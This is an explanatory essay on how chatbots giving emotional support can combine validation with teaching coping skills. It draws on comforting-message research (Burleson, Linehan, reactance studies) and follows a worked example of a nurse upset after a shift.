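# Validation and skill teaching in AI emotional support conversations

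## Two kinds of help: comfort and teaching

Emotional support means helping someone in distress by listening, comforting and sometimes suggesting what to do. Many people now seek it from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which use large language models to converse on almost any subject. A chatbot can comfort users so that they feel better and less alone with the problem. It can also teach them a way to cope next time, when they may not have a chatbot available. Friends, parents and counsellors give both kinds of help, and often find it hard to give both at once.

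In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. Use is more common among young people and growing fast. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists other surveys of adults with much higher figures than Pew's, from 24% to 47%. Part of the gap probably comes from wording, since "mental health" can cover more than emotional support.

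For example, a nurse gets home from a late shift and writes to a chatbot just before 1 a.m. At handover, her supervisor blamed her for a late medication in front of the whole team. She writes that she just stood there, that he obviously wants her gone, and that she can't stop replaying it.

The chatbot might validate the user's feelings by answering, "Standing there while everyone listened sounds humiliating. It makes sense that it's still going round in your head."

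Or it might give quite good advice: "Ask him for ten minutes tomorrow, away from the ward. Before you go in, write down when the medication was due and who was covering your patients."

The chatbot could instead start teaching her a skill by saying, "Whenever a scene keeps replaying, you can draw a line down a page and write only what a camera would have recorded on the left, and what you concluded from it on the right. Would you like to try one line now, so we can look at it together?"

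All three replies are reasonable. The first may help her feel understood, and the second gives her a plan for one conversation. The third could teach her a method that also works for a quarrel with her sister, if she does the writing.

### What separates one kind of help from the next

In everyday speech, "being supportive" can mean either comfort or teaching, so the terms need defining. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful starting point with its scoring guide for chatbot replies to distressed posts on the discussion site Reddit. The guide, developed with a clinical psychologist, covers nine behaviours and gives worded examples of each.

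Validation means showing a person that one understands their feeling and that the feeling makes sense in their situation. Chi and colleagues restrict it to feelings, so they classify praise for the person's character separately, as esteem support. A reply can validate the nurse's humiliation without agreeing with her belief that the supervisor wants her gone. Validation can vary in depth, but even a brief reply has to refer to what she feels.

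Reassurance means telling someone that the distress will pass, or that things will turn out better than they fear. Chi and colleagues class it as part of regulatory containment, their term for a wider category of calming behaviour, and one of their examples is the promise that "it will not always feel this loud". Reassurance tries to reduce the feeling rather than accept it as validation does, so it can come across as dismissive. The guide's example of a reply that fails to validate is "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal", which is something a kind person might say to calm a friend down.

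Advice is a recommendation about how to handle the present problem. It addresses the nurse's situation rather than her feeling. Even if it works perfectly, and she gets her ten minutes and the supervisor apologises, it may leave her with nothing to use when a different supervisor does the same thing later.

Reappraisal means changing how one feels about an event by changing how one interprets it. A chatbot can reinterpret an event for her by saying, "Perhaps he was under pressure himself, and you were the nearest person." This differs from advice because she doesn't have to do anything about the ward, and from reassurance because she gets a specific new interpretation, which she can accept or reject. But because the chatbot did the reinterpreting, she would have to come back for an interpretation of the next event.

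Skill teaching means helping a person learn a way of coping that they can later use without the helper. The exercise with the line down the page is also a form of reappraisal, since separating events from conclusions might help her see the evening differently. But here she does the separating herself and can do it again. So a chatbot may supply reappraisal or teach it, and you can't tell which from the name of the technique.

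None of the nine behaviours in the guide is advice or skill teaching. The closest is what Chi and colleagues call psychoeducation, which is general knowledge about how minds and bodies work, such as the fact that ordinary irritations feel bigger after four hours' sleep. A lesson may well include a fact like that, but knowing it doesn't yet give the nurse anything to do at one in the morning.

Their data do support separating comfort from changes of interpretation. Across 8,930 replies from the model GPT-5.6, a factor analysis (a statistical method that finds which scores rise and fall together) grouped validation, calming and esteem support on one factor, and reappraisal, psychoeducation and gentle pushback on the user's moral judgements on another. The two factors correlated at 0.31, so replies that comforted more tended, but only weakly, to reinterpret more. The guide has no category for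 whether a reply taught the user anything.

### Hard cases

Chi and colleagues would score a chatbot message like "breathe with me for a minute" as comfort. Their guide gives a reply that invites the user to take a slow breath together as an example of the highest level of calming. That seems right for one night. But if the chatbot counts the nurse through her breaths every evening for a month and she still needs the counting at the end, it has comforted her each time without teaching her to do the exercise on her own.

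The same breathing exercise becomes a lesson if, on the second evening, the chatbot explains what slow breathing does and when to use it, asks her to try a minute on her own before the next handover, and asks the day after how that went. Some cases fall in between, because people also learn from repetition. She might find herself doing the breathing in the medication room though nobody set out to teach her. The practical test is her unaided skill, meaning what she can do to cope when the chatbot is absent, and no one can judge that by reading the reply.

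A leading question is harder to classify. One example in the guide is "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?" Chi and colleagues count this as reappraisal, but at a lower level than a reply that offers a particular alternative. This ranking makes sense for measuring how much reframing a reply contains. A teacher might well reverse it, because the question leaves the thinking to the nurse. She remembers that a senior doctor was standing behind the supervisor, and works out on her own that the supervisor was frightened for himself.

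Still, the chatbot asked the right question at the right moment, and she may not have noticed the question. The fairest label for this is guided reappraisal. It becomes teaching when the chatbot points out the question and suggests that she ask it herself next time.

Advice may leave no skill behind, but it can also teach one. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, held design sessions with 17 young adults in the United States about how a chatbot should help people cope with emotion. One participant, aged 25, had used chatbots to word disagreements with her family. She said she didn't copy the text, but after a while "I'm kind of learning the structure by heart". She had picked up a reusable skill from repeated suggestions, without being given a lesson.

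### The steps of teaching a coping skill

People who teach coping skills, in therapy or in staff training, tend to follow much the same order. Here is how it would go for the nurse and her divided page.

1. Name it. The chatbot calls the exercise "two columns", so that she can remember it and ask for it.
2. Explain it. A scene that keeps replaying mixes what happened with what she made of it, and pulling the two apart shows her which part is open to doubt.
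3. Show it. The chatbot works through an example. "He raised the late medication at handover" goes on the left, and "everyone thinks I'm careless" goes on the right.
4. Practise it. She writes a line of her own.
5. Give feedback. She has put "he wants me gone" on the left. The chatbot asks whether a camera would have caught that, and she moves it.
6. Use it alone. After the next bad shift she fills in the columns on the bus, with the chatbot closed.
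7. Fade the help. Fading means withdrawing help step by step as the learner becomes able to manage alone. The chatbot gives a full example the first time, later only a reminder, later still only the name, and then nothing.

Psychologists know the middle of this list as behavioural skills training, which consists of instruction, modelling, rehearsal and feedback. The last two steps on the list overlap in practice, since a teacher usually starts to withdraw before the learner is fully on her own.

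A single message can cover the first three steps. The other four require the nurse to do something, and most require her to come back another day. Teaching therefore requires much more of her than validation, which requires nothing. It also means that a chatbot can produce something that looks like a lesson, with a named technique and a tidy explanation, and stop before any learning can happen.

### Why a designer would want to teach

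One reason is lasting benefit. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session. Two to three weeks later, the advice had brought no measurable gain in well-being. This shows that people can follow a chatbot's advice without measurable lasting benefit, but the trial tested advice, so it can't show that teaching would have done better.

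A chatbot is available even at one in the morning, but the nurse can't always use it when she needs help. The next time her supervisor raises his voice, she will be standing at a handover with her hands full. Whatever helps her then has to be something she already knows how to do.

Emotional support from chatbots may also make people reliant on them. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with language models, a broader group than those who seek support. Some of them prefer the chatbot to dealing with people. In a separate poll from the same centre, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 39% of US users felt they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers. That question was about use in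 general, so it applies to emotional support only by analogy. Amat-Lefort and colleagues raise a more specific concern, that leaning on a chatbot may discourage people from seeking professional help. These findings are reason for designers to be cautious, but they fall well short of showing that comfort from a chatbot makes people dependent.

Some users want the teaching for its own sake. In Liu and Ishfaq's sessions, participants who chose to design a chatbot for learning about emotion asked for role play, daily habits and feedback. One wanted it to invent situations and judge her responses, because "you don't know what you are not good at". Another wanted the help to decrease gradually, until "you take the training wheels off". A third thought the chatbot should perhaps stop answering when a user kept asking the same question.

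These wishes deserve somewhat less weight because there were only 17 participants, and the scenario they worked from already described a learning path that would help the user need the chatbot less over time. The idea of fading therefore came partly from the scenario.

Participants in the same sessions also had to work to get decent support, a less obvious finding that may matter more. Before describing her problem, one participant had to warn the chatbot that a suggestion to get some space would make her feel worse. She was drawing on what Liu and Ishfaq call emotional self-efficacy, the ability to understand and manage one's own emotional needs and responses. They argue that chatbots should strengthen this ability. Users now need a good deal of it to get good support, which puts those who have the least at a disadvantage.

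These are mostly a designer's reasons, though, and the nurse, who didn't ask for a course, may share none of them tonight. An agent that only validated her would run little risk of offending her, but it might leave her no better prepared for the next handover. If it went straight to the two columns, it might offer her something sound and useful, yet she might still hear a second person telling her she had handled things badly. Can an agent teach skills without making the person feel dismissed?

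## Validation and what makes a comforting message work

A chatbot has to be able to comfort the nurse before it can teach her anything without seeming to dismiss her. Well-meant messages don't always comfort people. Communication researchers have studied comforting messages since around 1980, mostly by looking at what people say to upset friends. Clinical psychologists have a separate account of how therapists validate their clients.

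### Burleson's nine levels

In 1982 the American communication researcher Brant Burleson ranked comforting messages by their person-centredness, meaning how far they acknowledge, elaborate and legitimise the other person's feelings. *The Influence of Communication Modality on Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Conversations between Friends* (Youngvorst, 2018) gives the full ranking, with a sample message at each level for a student who has failed a test. The nine levels fall into three bands.

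| Band | Level | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Condemns the feeling |
| Low | 2 | Challenges the person's right to feel it |
| Low | 3 | Ignores it, often by telling the person to forget the matter |
| Moderate | 4 | Draws attention away from the event and the feeling |
| Moderate | 5 | Acknowledges the feeling, without helping the person understand or cope with it |
| Moderate | 6 | Explains the event in a way that leaves feelings out, often by pointing to mitigating circumstances |
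| High | 7 | Names the feeling and explains it briefly, often adding a remedy |
| High | 8 | Acknowledges the feeling and explains it at length |
| High | 9 | Helps the person see the feeling in a wider context |

A low-band reply to the nurse might be, "You're making too much of this. The medication was late, so he had to say something. Forget about it and get some sleep."

She might get this message from the moderate band: "I'm sorry, that sounds like a horrible end to a shift. Handovers are tense on every ward, and he may just have been tired. Why not put on something silly and give your mind a rest?"

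An example from the high band is "He blamed you in front of people you have to face again tomorrow, and you had no chance to answer. I can see why that feels humiliating, and why it's hard to sleep with another shift coming. Which moment do you keep going back to?"

The moderate reply offers sympathy, an excuse for the supervisor and a distraction, then closes the subject. It is still friendly, and plenty of people would be glad of it. Low replies can be friendly too. Youngvorst trained one person in each of 246 pairs of friends to give support at one of the three levels, and the training sheet for the low level reads like ordinary well-meant advice. One tip was to tell the friend that "dwelling on the problem may not help".

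The bands are easier to tell apart than the levels inside them. Changing the subject is level four in the ranking, which is moderate, yet Youngvorst's sheet for the low condition also recommends it ("go grab a drink"). The sample message for the top level acknowledges that failing the test hurts, then suggests that the student may have learned what kind of questions the teacher asks. That suggestion is reappraisal, done by the speaker on the student's behalf, so a message can reach the top of the scale partly by doing something other than validating.

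### Linehan's six levels

Psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour. She also created a scale only for validation. Palo Alto University's summary of validation in DBT lists the scale's levels, which are easiest to follow with an example of what a chatbot might write to the nurse at each one.

1. Pay attention, and show it. "I'm following. What happened after he said it?"
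2. Reflect accurately, without distorting or adding. "He brought up the late medication in front of everyone, and you just stood there."
3. Put into words what she hasn't said, as a question, and be willing to be wrong. "Were you also wondering what the others thought?"
4. Make sense of the reaction through her history or her biology. "You were at the end of a late shift, and tired people often freeze."
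5. Treat the reaction as normal. "Most people would feel humiliated if a boss did that in front of the team."
6. Be genuine, in manner and tone. "Ouch. No wonder you're still awake."

Both scales rank explaining why a feeling makes sense above just acknowledging it. The DBT summary adds that behaviour can be understandable without being acceptable or effective. A chatbot could therefore tell her that her silence at the handover was understandable and still help her to speak up later.

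All six levels of Linehan's scale are things a therapist should do, so it has no equivalent of Burleson's low band. The scale covers behaviour as well as feelings, so a therapist can validate both a person's freezing and their humiliation.

The scales differ most at the top. None of Linehan's levels involves encouraging the person to see the event differently. DBT leaves that to its change techniques, and *The who and what of validation* (2022) describes the whole treatment as a balance between validation and behavioural change. A suggestion that the nurse has at least learned something about her supervisor might score a nine on Burleson's scale, but in Linehan's terms the speaker would have stopped validating and started on change. Linehan's division is more useful for a chatbot meant to do both, because it shows when the conversation has moved from validation to change.

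Burleson's sample message for level eight includes the speaker's own experience of failing tests. A chatbot that wrote "I've been there" would be lying, but it could truthfully tell the nurse what most people would feel, as in Linehan's fifth level.

### How much difference the message makes

High and Dillard (2012) combined 23 studies in a meta-analysis and found that outcomes improved steadily as messages became more person-centred. The link was stronger for how helpful people judged a message to be (perceived effectiveness) than for whether it helped the recipient (actual effectiveness). It was weaker in studies where someone working for the researchers (a confederate) played the comforter in a live conversation.

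In all but two of the 23 studies, participants responded to scenarios instead of talking about a problem of their own. In the other two, people discussed a real problem with a confederate, and the correlation between person-centredness and how much better they felt afterwards was 0.25. This means differences in person-centredness account for about 6% of the variation in improvement. Youngvorst cites interaction studies in which the share was somewhat higher but still under 15%, both for emotional improvement and for people's ratings of the support.

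The gap isn't very surprising. In a typical scenario study, the participant reads nine prepared messages about the same imaginary break-up and rates each one. Participants can judge only the wording, and most people know what a sensitive message looks like. In a live conversation, the listener also sees the speaker's face, hears their tone of voice, and has often been their friend for years. The speaker can also correct a clumsy remark a moment later.

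People who grade chatbots by reading their replies are measuring something like perceived effectiveness, so a model's grades could improve a great deal while its users feel only slightly better. Still, a small improvement is worth having when it requires only a better choice of sentence.

Grading replies one at a time can also undervalue support that is spread over several short remarks. In *Verbal Person Centeredness in Interaction*, MacGeorge, Branch and colleagues (2019) recorded 320 pairs of friends discussing a problem one of them had, and coded each separate thought the helper expressed. They found that people achieve person-centredness somewhat differently in conversation than in a single written message. A friend who asks four short questions and says "oh no" in the right place may be supporting someone very well, though none of those remarks would score highly alone.

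It's also hard to separate validation from the other qualities of good comforting. Youngvorst's raters scored each conversation separately for validation, concern, attention to emotion, sensitivity and effectiveness, among other qualities, and every pair of these scores correlated at 0.96 or more. Either good comforters do all these things together, or raters form one overall impression and mark everything to match. In both cases, we can't tell from findings about person-centredness how much of the benefit comes from validation itself.

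High-band support may be rare. Janson (2012), in *The Impact of Emotional Distress*, asked students at the University of Minnesota to recall a recent break-up and choose which of three messages most resembled the support they had received. Most chose the moderate message (164 people), followed by the low one (86) and the high one (46). The study relied on memory and offered only three messages, which limits the result. But if it is roughly right, a chatbot that reliably writes high-band replies gives many people a kind of support they seldom get from friends.

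Janson also tested an objection to ranking messages. Later work by Burleson and others suggested that quality matters most when people are moderately upset, because someone barely upset has little reason to consider a message carefully and someone in extreme distress can't take it in. In Janson's scenarios, high-band messages came out best whether the imagined break-up was mildly, moderately or severely upsetting. The participants were only imagining their distress, so this doesn't show that a long, thoughtful reply suits someone who is actually distraught.

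### Why talking might change the feeling

In 1998, Burleson and his colleague Daena Goldsmith proposed an explanation, the theory of conversationally induced reappraisal. It builds on the work of the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who held that emotions come from how people appraise events, above all whether an event threatens them and whether they can cope with it. If so, a comforter can't remove a feeling directly. The nurse is upset because she thinks the scene at the handover means her supervisor wants her gone, and a kind word won't help for long while she believes that.

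A comforter can set up a conversation in which the distressed person revises the appraisal herself. Youngvorst gives the theory's three conditions for this: the person must be willing to talk, the conversation must stay on her feelings about the event, and she must describe those feelings at some length, as part of a story.

Suppose the chatbot asks which moment she keeps going back to. She writes that it was when she looked round the room and nobody would meet her eye. She had taken that to mean they agreed with him. Once she has typed it, she remembers that she looks at the floor too whenever he does this to somebody else. She finds this different reading of the scene by answering a question about the feeling, without the chatbot offering an interpretation.

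*How does the comforting process work?* (Jones and Wirtz, 2006) was the first experimental test of this chain. Each of the 258 participants talked about an upsetting event with a confederate trained to show low, moderate or high levels of person-centredness and of nonverbal immediacy (warmth in posture, face and voice). Participants then completed several scales, and the researchers fitted a statistical model of how the measures influenced one another.

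The model largely supported the theory. Person-centred comfort encouraged people to put their thoughts and emotions into words, which helped them reappraise the event, and reappraisal strongly affected how much better they felt. The positive emotion words people used, together with reappraisal, explained part of the benefit. But comfort also improved feelings directly, so some of the benefit may come simply from another person's warmth.

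That direct effect was for words and nonverbal warmth combined, and a text chatbot has only words. The timing is also a weakness, because participants reported both their reappraisal and their improvement after the conversation had ended. Someone who already felt better for another reason might well describe the event more positively. The results are consistent with the theory's order of events but can't establish it.

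### Comfort from a computer program

Youngvorst's experiment gives some reason to think that comforting can still work when people aren't together in person. Pairs of friends talked in person, over Skype or by text message, and neither the friends' ratings of the support nor those of outside raters differed significantly between the three. People who received support by text or Skype reported more reappraisal than those who met in person. Perhaps writing slows people down enough to examine their thoughts. But the pairs were already friends, so the results may not hold for people without a shared history.

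In two experiments reported in *Evaluating the Scope and Theoretical Mechanisms of Person-Centered Social Support* (Rains, Pavlich and colleagues, 2020), participants described a personal problem to a program called ListenerBot instead of a friend. The program gave one group replies high in person-centredness and the other group replies low in it. The replies were prepared in advance and were the same for everyone in a group. Distress fell further in the group that received the highly person-centred replies. In both experiments, the data fitted a chain in which the replies made people feel validated, feeling validated led them to reappraise the situation, and reappraisal reduced their distress.

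ListenerBot's replies were generic, so it couldn't have understood anyone's problem, but people still felt validated. That is a reason for designers to be a little wary of treating "I felt understood" as proof of understanding. The result also suggests that current chatbots have an advantage over the program Rains and colleagues used, because they can refer to details such as the handover and the late medication.

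Contrary to one part of the theory, however, the better replies didn't lead participants to discuss their thoughts and emotions any more than the worse ones did. In Jones and Wirtz's experiment, people talked about their thoughts and emotions first, and the rethinking followed. The prepared replies may have given participants too little to respond to. People may also rethink an event without saying so, which would make the number of words about feelings a poor measure of rethinking. Until someone tests this with a chatbot that adapts to what people write, designers have little basis for treating long, emotional messages from users as a sign that comfort is working.

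In a later experiment, reported in *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time* (2021), 281 people talked with a computerised supporter. They rated their distress, reappraisal and sense of validation before the conversation, after each of four supportive messages, and at the end. Distress fell by uneven amounts over successive messages when these were highly person-centred, while successive messages low in person-centredness had little effect.

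Yet both groups finished significantly less distressed than they began. If the low replies did little, the relief in that group must have come from something else, such as writing the problem down or having a break from it. Users' distress ratings can therefore improve by the end of a chat even when the chatbot is mildly dismissive. Researchers who only compared ratings before and after the chat, without testing a second version of the chatbot, would wrongly credit its replies for the improvement.

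### What validation does to mood and body

Most laboratory studies of validation, like most of the person-centredness studies, compare good support with bad support. In an experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011), summarised in *The who and what of validation*, undergraduates did stressful mathematics while receiving feedback that validated or invalidated their reactions. Negative feeling, heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating that rises with arousal) all rose in the invalidated group. In the validated group, heart rate fell, skin conductance rose less, and negative feeling didn't change significantly.

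The validated students were calmer in some respects but no happier, and most of the difference between the groups came from harm to the invalidated students. A later study in the same summary added a third group who received neutral feedback. Validation did no better than neutral feedback, while invalidation again raised people's heart rates. These experiments give stronger evidence that dismissal hurts than that validation soothes. For a chatbot with a skill to teach, avoiding low-band messages is therefore more urgent than perfecting high-band ones. People can also come to resist poor comfort, not just dislike it, which is covered with the effects of badly timed advice.

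Three experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Cheavens and colleagues found a different benefit. Neuroscience News' *The Power of Validation in Helping People Stay Positive* reports that 307 undergraduates spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had felt intense anger, then told a researcher about it. Some got validating responses, such as "Of course you'd be angry about that". Others heard "That doesn't sound like anger" or "Why would that make you so angry?"

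Recalling the event lowered everyone's positive feelings. Once the students began to talk, those who received validation returned to their starting level or rose above it, while the others didn't recover. Two of the experiments also tracked general mood at five points. It followed much the same course, and mostly kept getting worse for the students whose anger the researcher questioned. Negative feelings didn't differ significantly between the groups. Validated students were apparently still angry but had kept more of their good mood.

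These experiments also had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from validation and how much from invalidation. One question they used, "Why would that make you so angry?", is close to what a well-meaning chatbot might ask to explore a feeling. Youngvorst's sheet for high person-centredness recommends "How does that make you feel?", which invites an answer without asking the person to justify the feeling.

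*The who and what of validation* also reports a new experiment to test whether the effect depends on the emotion. The 126 participants listened to two recorded stories of rejection, one about a disappointed mother and one about a disastrous job interview, and rated their emotions after each. A computer then identified each person's strongest emotion and told them that either 90% or only 10% of others had reported similarly.

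People who generally had more trouble managing their emotions gained more positive feeling when the feedback validated shame or sadness, and less when it validated fear. The humiliated nurse is closer to the shame or sadness case. But statistics showing people that they are not alone are a limited form of validation, roughly Linehan's fifth level expressed as a number. The researchers also ran many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would be significant by luck, so this evidence is too weak for a designer to base separate rules for shame and fear on it.

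### Is validation passive?

Research on reappraisal suggests that users may do some mental work while a chatbot validates them, rather than only resting before they start to learn. In experiments by Jones and Wirtz and by Rains and colleagues, good comfort went together with people seeing their situation differently, and that change accounted for part of their relief.

One objection is that people who reappraise an event after receiving a highly person-centred message may only be accepting the comforter's interpretation. Such messages can include a new perspective, as the one about the teacher's questions shows. Youngvorst's training sheet for the high condition even includes an instruction to explain why the experience "may be good in the long run". To test this objection, researchers would need to compare replies that only validate with replies that also reinterpret. That should be feasible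 with chatbots, since Chi and colleagues found only a weak link between comforting and reinterpreting in the replies they scored.

Rains and colleagues' results count somewhat against the objection, because in their path model the replies led to reappraisal through people's sense that the program had validated their feelings. But the same high-band replies might have produced the sense of validation and the new perspective separately, and a path model can't fully distinguish between these explanations.

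Validation might also help people learn without making them rethink anything. *The who and what of validation* describes a clinical theory that validation makes negative emotion less intense, which frees people to learn and use ways of managing it. The first step is weaker than it sounds, because negative feelings didn't fall reliably in Shenk and Fruzzetti's experiment or in those of Cheavens and colleagues.

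Cheavens suggests instead that validation protects positive feelings, which keep people curious and able to hear how they might change. This explanation fits the results better. If it's right, the nurse could learn something while still upset, as long as she had enough goodwill left to be interested. It's still a conjecture, because the experiments didn't give the students feedback or teach them anything afterward.

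So comfort and learning overlap more than their names suggest, at least when the comforter asks about a feeling and leaves the person room to answer. If the nurse works out for herself why nobody met her eye, she has done once, perhaps without noticing, much of what the two columns would train her to do deliberately. We can't tell from these experiments whether she could do it again at the next handover, because the researchers measured how people felt about the problem they had just discussed, not how they coped alone with a new one.

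## Why advice and teaching given too early feel dismissive

Suppose the nurse has just written that she stood there and can't stop replaying it, and the chatbot goes straight to the two columns, saying, "There's a technique that works well for this. Have you got a pen and some paper?" The reply is polite and the technique is reasonable, but she may well close the app feeling worse. This is premature problem-solving, which means offering solutions or techniques before the person feels understood or the problem is known.

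Most people have given or received advice or teaching that came too early, so the explanation for why it feels dismissive can seem too obvious to need evidence. The explanation has four steps.

1. By offering a lesson, a helper implies that the other person lacks something.
2. By offering it before showing any understanding, the helper also implies that the problem is simple, or that the feeling itself is the fault.
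3. People resist messages that imply these things.
4. A lesson that comes too early therefore costs the person comfort. It also costs them learning, because people seldom practise something they are resisting.

There is good evidence that people resist dismissive messages, and fairly good evidence that they resist pushy teaching. There is much less evidence on whether the timing of a lesson matters by itself.

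### What an offer of help implies

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based their theory of politeness on face, which covers nearly everyone's wishes to keep other people's respect and to act without interference. A face threat is a remark or act that goes against either wish, and advice can go against both. "Ask him for ten minutes tomorrow" puts some pressure on the nurse to do it and implies that she hadn't thought of it. A lesson may threaten her self-respect more than advice does, because it concerns how she handles her own mind in general, not just one conversation. She has also already lost face once that evening, in front of her whole team.

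Miller and Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into changes they feel unsure about. In *Conversations about Change* (2013), they place helpers on a scale from directing, through guiding, to following. A helper who directs is implicitly telling the other person, "I know what you should do, and here's how to do it." They call the impulse to direct the righting reflex, the desire to fix what seems wrong with someone and set them promptly on a better course. It usually comes from kindness, so helpers rarely notice it in themselves. Language models also tend to give advice early.

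Miller and Rollnick have tried an exercise with people all over the world in which one person names a change they have been putting off, and a partner explains why they should make it, tells them how, and urges them to do it. Perhaps one person in 20 finds this helpful. Most feel a mix of anger, defensiveness, discomfort and powerlessness, and many feel that the partner hasn't heard them. When the partner asks a few questions and listens instead, people usually say they felt understood and more able to change. These are trainers' impressions, and the advising partner's script allows no listening, so the exercise exaggerates what an ordinary helper does.

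Their explanation is that people who are unsure about something already know the arguments on both sides. When a helper argues for one side, they defend the other, and people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. The nurse may half suspect that she has read too much into the handover. If the chatbot starts arguing for that view, she will probably list every sign that her supervisor wants her gone and become more convinced of it.

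Teaching someone a skill implies that they lack it, which is most damaging when they didn't ask to be taught. *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, Lisa, who opened her third therapy session by asking, "So, what do we do now?" Teaching her something at that point would imply nothing she hadn't already said herself. The same is true of the young adults in Liu and Ishfaq's design sessions who wanted role play and feedback from a chatbot.

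A chatbot may also threaten face less than a colleague would, since no one else is in the room and the program won't repeat the story at work. But this can't remove the problem altogether, because people in the ListenerBot experiments felt less validated when a program gave them dismissive replies, even though they had no reputation to lose with it.

### When the helper hasn't understood yet

A helper who teaches too soon may not know the facts. If a nurse's supervisor has humiliated three other nurses since the spring, she may be right that he wants her gone, and calling her union might help her more than a two-column written exercise.

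Even if the chatbot has the facts right, opening with the two columns suggests that her interpretation of the evening is the problem, before the chatbot has acknowledged that the evening was bad. Aviram (2015), in *Testing the Context Responsivity Hypothesis*, cites a warning from the therapists Burns and Auerbach that a therapist who presses on with cognitive therapy when a client won't cooperate risks conveying that the client's perceptions are irrational or invalid. They advised putting such techniques "temporarily on the shelf" while a patient is stuck, angry or very upset. This is a clinical judgement, though it comes from people who believed in the techniques.

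An experiment with married people gives some evidence that people read more into a careless message than its literal content. *How the comforting process fails* (2020) reports results from 325 adults who had disagreed with their spouse. Each read one supportive message and imagined it came from someone they knew. According to Medical Xpress' *Validation may be best way to support stressed out friends and family* (2020), there were six messages, two each at low, moderate and high person-centredness. One of the low ones was "Nobody is worth getting so worked up about. Stop being so depressed."

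People found the low messages more domineering than the others and their arguments weaker. The second result is a little surprising, because a message telling someone to calm down hardly contains an argument. Perhaps readers looked for the speaker's reasons for the advice and found none, since nothing in the message referred to their own situation. If so, a chatbot could make the same lesson more convincing just by showing that it knows what happened at the handover.

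The nurse's case differs a lot from that experiment, however. "Stop being so depressed" is close to an insult, while the two columns are an offer of help that happens to skip over her feelings. The lesson would probably fall near the border between low and moderate on Burleson's scale. The experiment shows that people see dominance in messages that dismiss a feeling, and we have to extrapolate to apply that finding to messages that merely teach too soon.

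### Reactance to comfort

Reactance is the urge to resist a message that seems to limit one's freedom to think, feel or choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and researchers have mostly used it to explain why persuasion fails. According to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, people try to restore their freedom by ignoring the message or by doing the forbidden thing to prove they still can. When someone is being comforted, the freedom at stake is often the freedom to feel upset. "Don't take it so hard" is phrased as an instruction about how to feel, which most people can't follow even if they want to.

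Participants who read the low messages about their marriage reported feeling angry and mentally criticising the message as they read. The results in *How the comforting process fails* fitted a chain in which low messages seemed to threaten people's freedom, the threat provoked reactance, and people who felt reactance reported less emotional improvement. In *Support features, psychological reactance, and support outcomes*, Brisini and Wang (2024) also found that reactance helped to explain how people responded to support from friends and dating partners.

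The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the marriage messages were invented, and that most participants were white, heterosexual and in their first marriage. As in the other scenario studies, people might be more forgiving of a real friend, or less forgiving because a friend ought to know better.

Grief is a harder test because nobody can solve the problem. *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance* (2025) reports two experiments on comforting people whose parent had died, one in a laboratory and one in an online survey. The researchers varied how person-centred the message was, and whether and when the supporter mentioned a bereavement of their own.

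Moderately person-centred messages produced less reactance than low ones, and people rated the support as better. They judged the moderate messages as effective as the high ones. As in the marriage experiment, a perceived threat to freedom, followed by reactance, linked poor messages to less emotional improvement and to "source derogation", which means thinking less of the person who tried to help. The effects of the supporter's own story depended on when it came and what surrounded it, and reactance didn't explain those differences.

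The result for moderate messages is encouraging for designers of chatbots that teach. If it carries over to them, "I'm sorry, that sounds like a horrible end to a shift" may be enough to stop the nurse resisting the suggestion that follows, even though it doesn't fully describe her humiliation. The finding about source derogation also matters, because few people practise an exercise from a teacher they have just judged badly.

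But people's ratings may not capture the whole effect. In the experiment described in *How Do Qualities of Supportive Conversations Affect Heart Rate Variability*, 69 bereaved young adults talked about their parent's death with trained confederates. The researchers measured the participants' bodily stress by tracking small changes in the timing of their heartbeats. Those who received highly person-centred support recovered faster. Moderate comfort may therefore be enough to prevent resistance but less effective at calming people down.

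### Switching teaching on and off

The experiments on comforting messages didn't involve teaching. The most direct evidence on teaching comes from therapists who taught parents how to manage difficult children. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, first coded what therapists did and how clients reacted in videotaped sessions. They counted behaviour that went against the therapist's direction as noncompliance, such as disagreeing, interrupting, wandering off the subject or ignoring a suggestion. Noncompliance was significantly more likely just after the therapist did something coded as "teach" or "confront", and less likely after "support" or "facilitate".

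This pattern could also have arisen because therapists taught more when a parent was already resisting. So Patterson and Forgatch ran an experiment with an ABAB design, which alternates between two conditions with the same person, A then B, and then repeats both. If the person's behaviour changes each time B begins and changes back each time A returns, luck or a gradually worsening mood is an unlikely cause.

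*Validating the Simplified Therapist Demand and Support Code* (Olson, 2021) describes a parent training session in which therapists followed instructions to alternate confronting and teaching with facilitating and supporting. Noncompliance rose when they confronted and taught.

The subtitle of Patterson and Forgatch's paper calls this a paradox for the behaviour modifier, because a behaviour therapist's job is to teach, and teaching made the clients less cooperative. This happened even in parent training, where clients would have expected lessons. But being taught how to raise one's own child is especially hard on a parent's self-respect.

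The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about teaching. By Olson's account, the therapists started and stopped teaching and confronting at the same time, so we can't tell how much effect teaching would have had alone. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions, and a parent who argues with a lesson may still use it later.

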